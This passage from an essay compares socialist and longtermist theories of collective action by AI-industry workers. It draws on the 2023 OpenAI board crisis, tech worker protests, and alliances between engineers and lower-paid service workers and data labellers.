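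Socialists and longtermists disagree about why AI workers would act and what their action should achieve. In Marx's theory, capitalism creates the agent by giving millions of people the same interest. Longtermists rely on conviction, so they have to find or persuade each person, but they need far fewer people. Socialists want to change who owns and directs AI, while longtermists might accept the present owners if they built it safely.

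They also differ over who can hold the insiders to account. Union members can vote out their leaders, but people not yet born cannot remove someone who claims to act for them. Marx described a similar risk for the French peasants whom Louis Bonaparte claimed to represent.

OpenAI's crisis in 2023 fits neither theory well. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, had ties to effective altruism, the movement in which longtermism developed. The directors had the legal power that cautious insiders are supposed to need, but the staff overrode them, using the collective power that socialists hope for to reinstate Altman.

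If Cohen is right that power and need no longer go together, socialists depend on conviction nearly as much as longtermists do. Scott Alexander's proposal for a union of AI staff combines parts of both approaches, since it would organise scarce insiders around a fear many of them already have.

### An ally or a trigger

A socialist can give up the five-premise argument and still think AI workers matter. They might be allies who contribute leverage and knowledge to a wider movement, or their protests might prompt larger groups to act. Neither role requires them to be a majority, to be poor or to share every interest of the people they help.

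Tarnoff defends the first role: "Socialism needs friends in the middle, but it must be led from below." He wants engineers to join coalitions led by security guards, drivers and warehouse workers, because people in a secure position can change sides too easily to lead. Tan and Redwine focus more on what engineers would lose by acting alone. They think any challenge to technology companies will remain "partial and fragile" unless engineers join a common struggle with cafeteria staff and content moderators.

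Such alliances have sometimes formed. When Amazon warehouse workers in Minnesota struck for a day in July 2019, office staff involved in the company's climate campaign travelled from Seattle to support them, bringing hundreds of messages from colleagues. This help was welcome, but it required much less of the office staff than stopping their own work would have.

The evidence that protests over social issues trigger wider worker activism is mixed. Tan and colleagues linked such protests to later labour activism, but only within the same company. Maven's opponents clearly encouraged people elsewhere in the industry. Within about a month of Google's decision, employees at Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce had written letters against their own companies' government contracts. But those employees were mostly office workers, like Google's, so the example did not spread to the people with the least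 power.

In Silicon Valley, subcontracted service workers organised first. About 5,000 of them, earning around $20,000 a year on average, unionised between 2014 and 2017, before the Maven protest. Stephanie Parker, who helped to organise the Google walkout, said that seeing cafeteria workers and security guards make demands had inspired her and prepared her to identify with other workers' struggles. On this evidence, the service workers' organising prompted engineers, among others, to act.

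Following the lead of lower-paid workers would also be difficult, because scarce researchers hold most of the leverage in such a coalition and can withdraw it whenever they dislike a decision. Researchers might also want a long pause in training, while labellers in Nairobi need the next contract to pay their rent. A union coalition could try to settle this conflict by asking for severance or guaranteed pay for contractors during a safety delay. The cost would be small for an AI company. Paying 1,000 labellers $240 a month for six months would come to $1.44 million, less than three senior engineers would lose on their shares in the example above.
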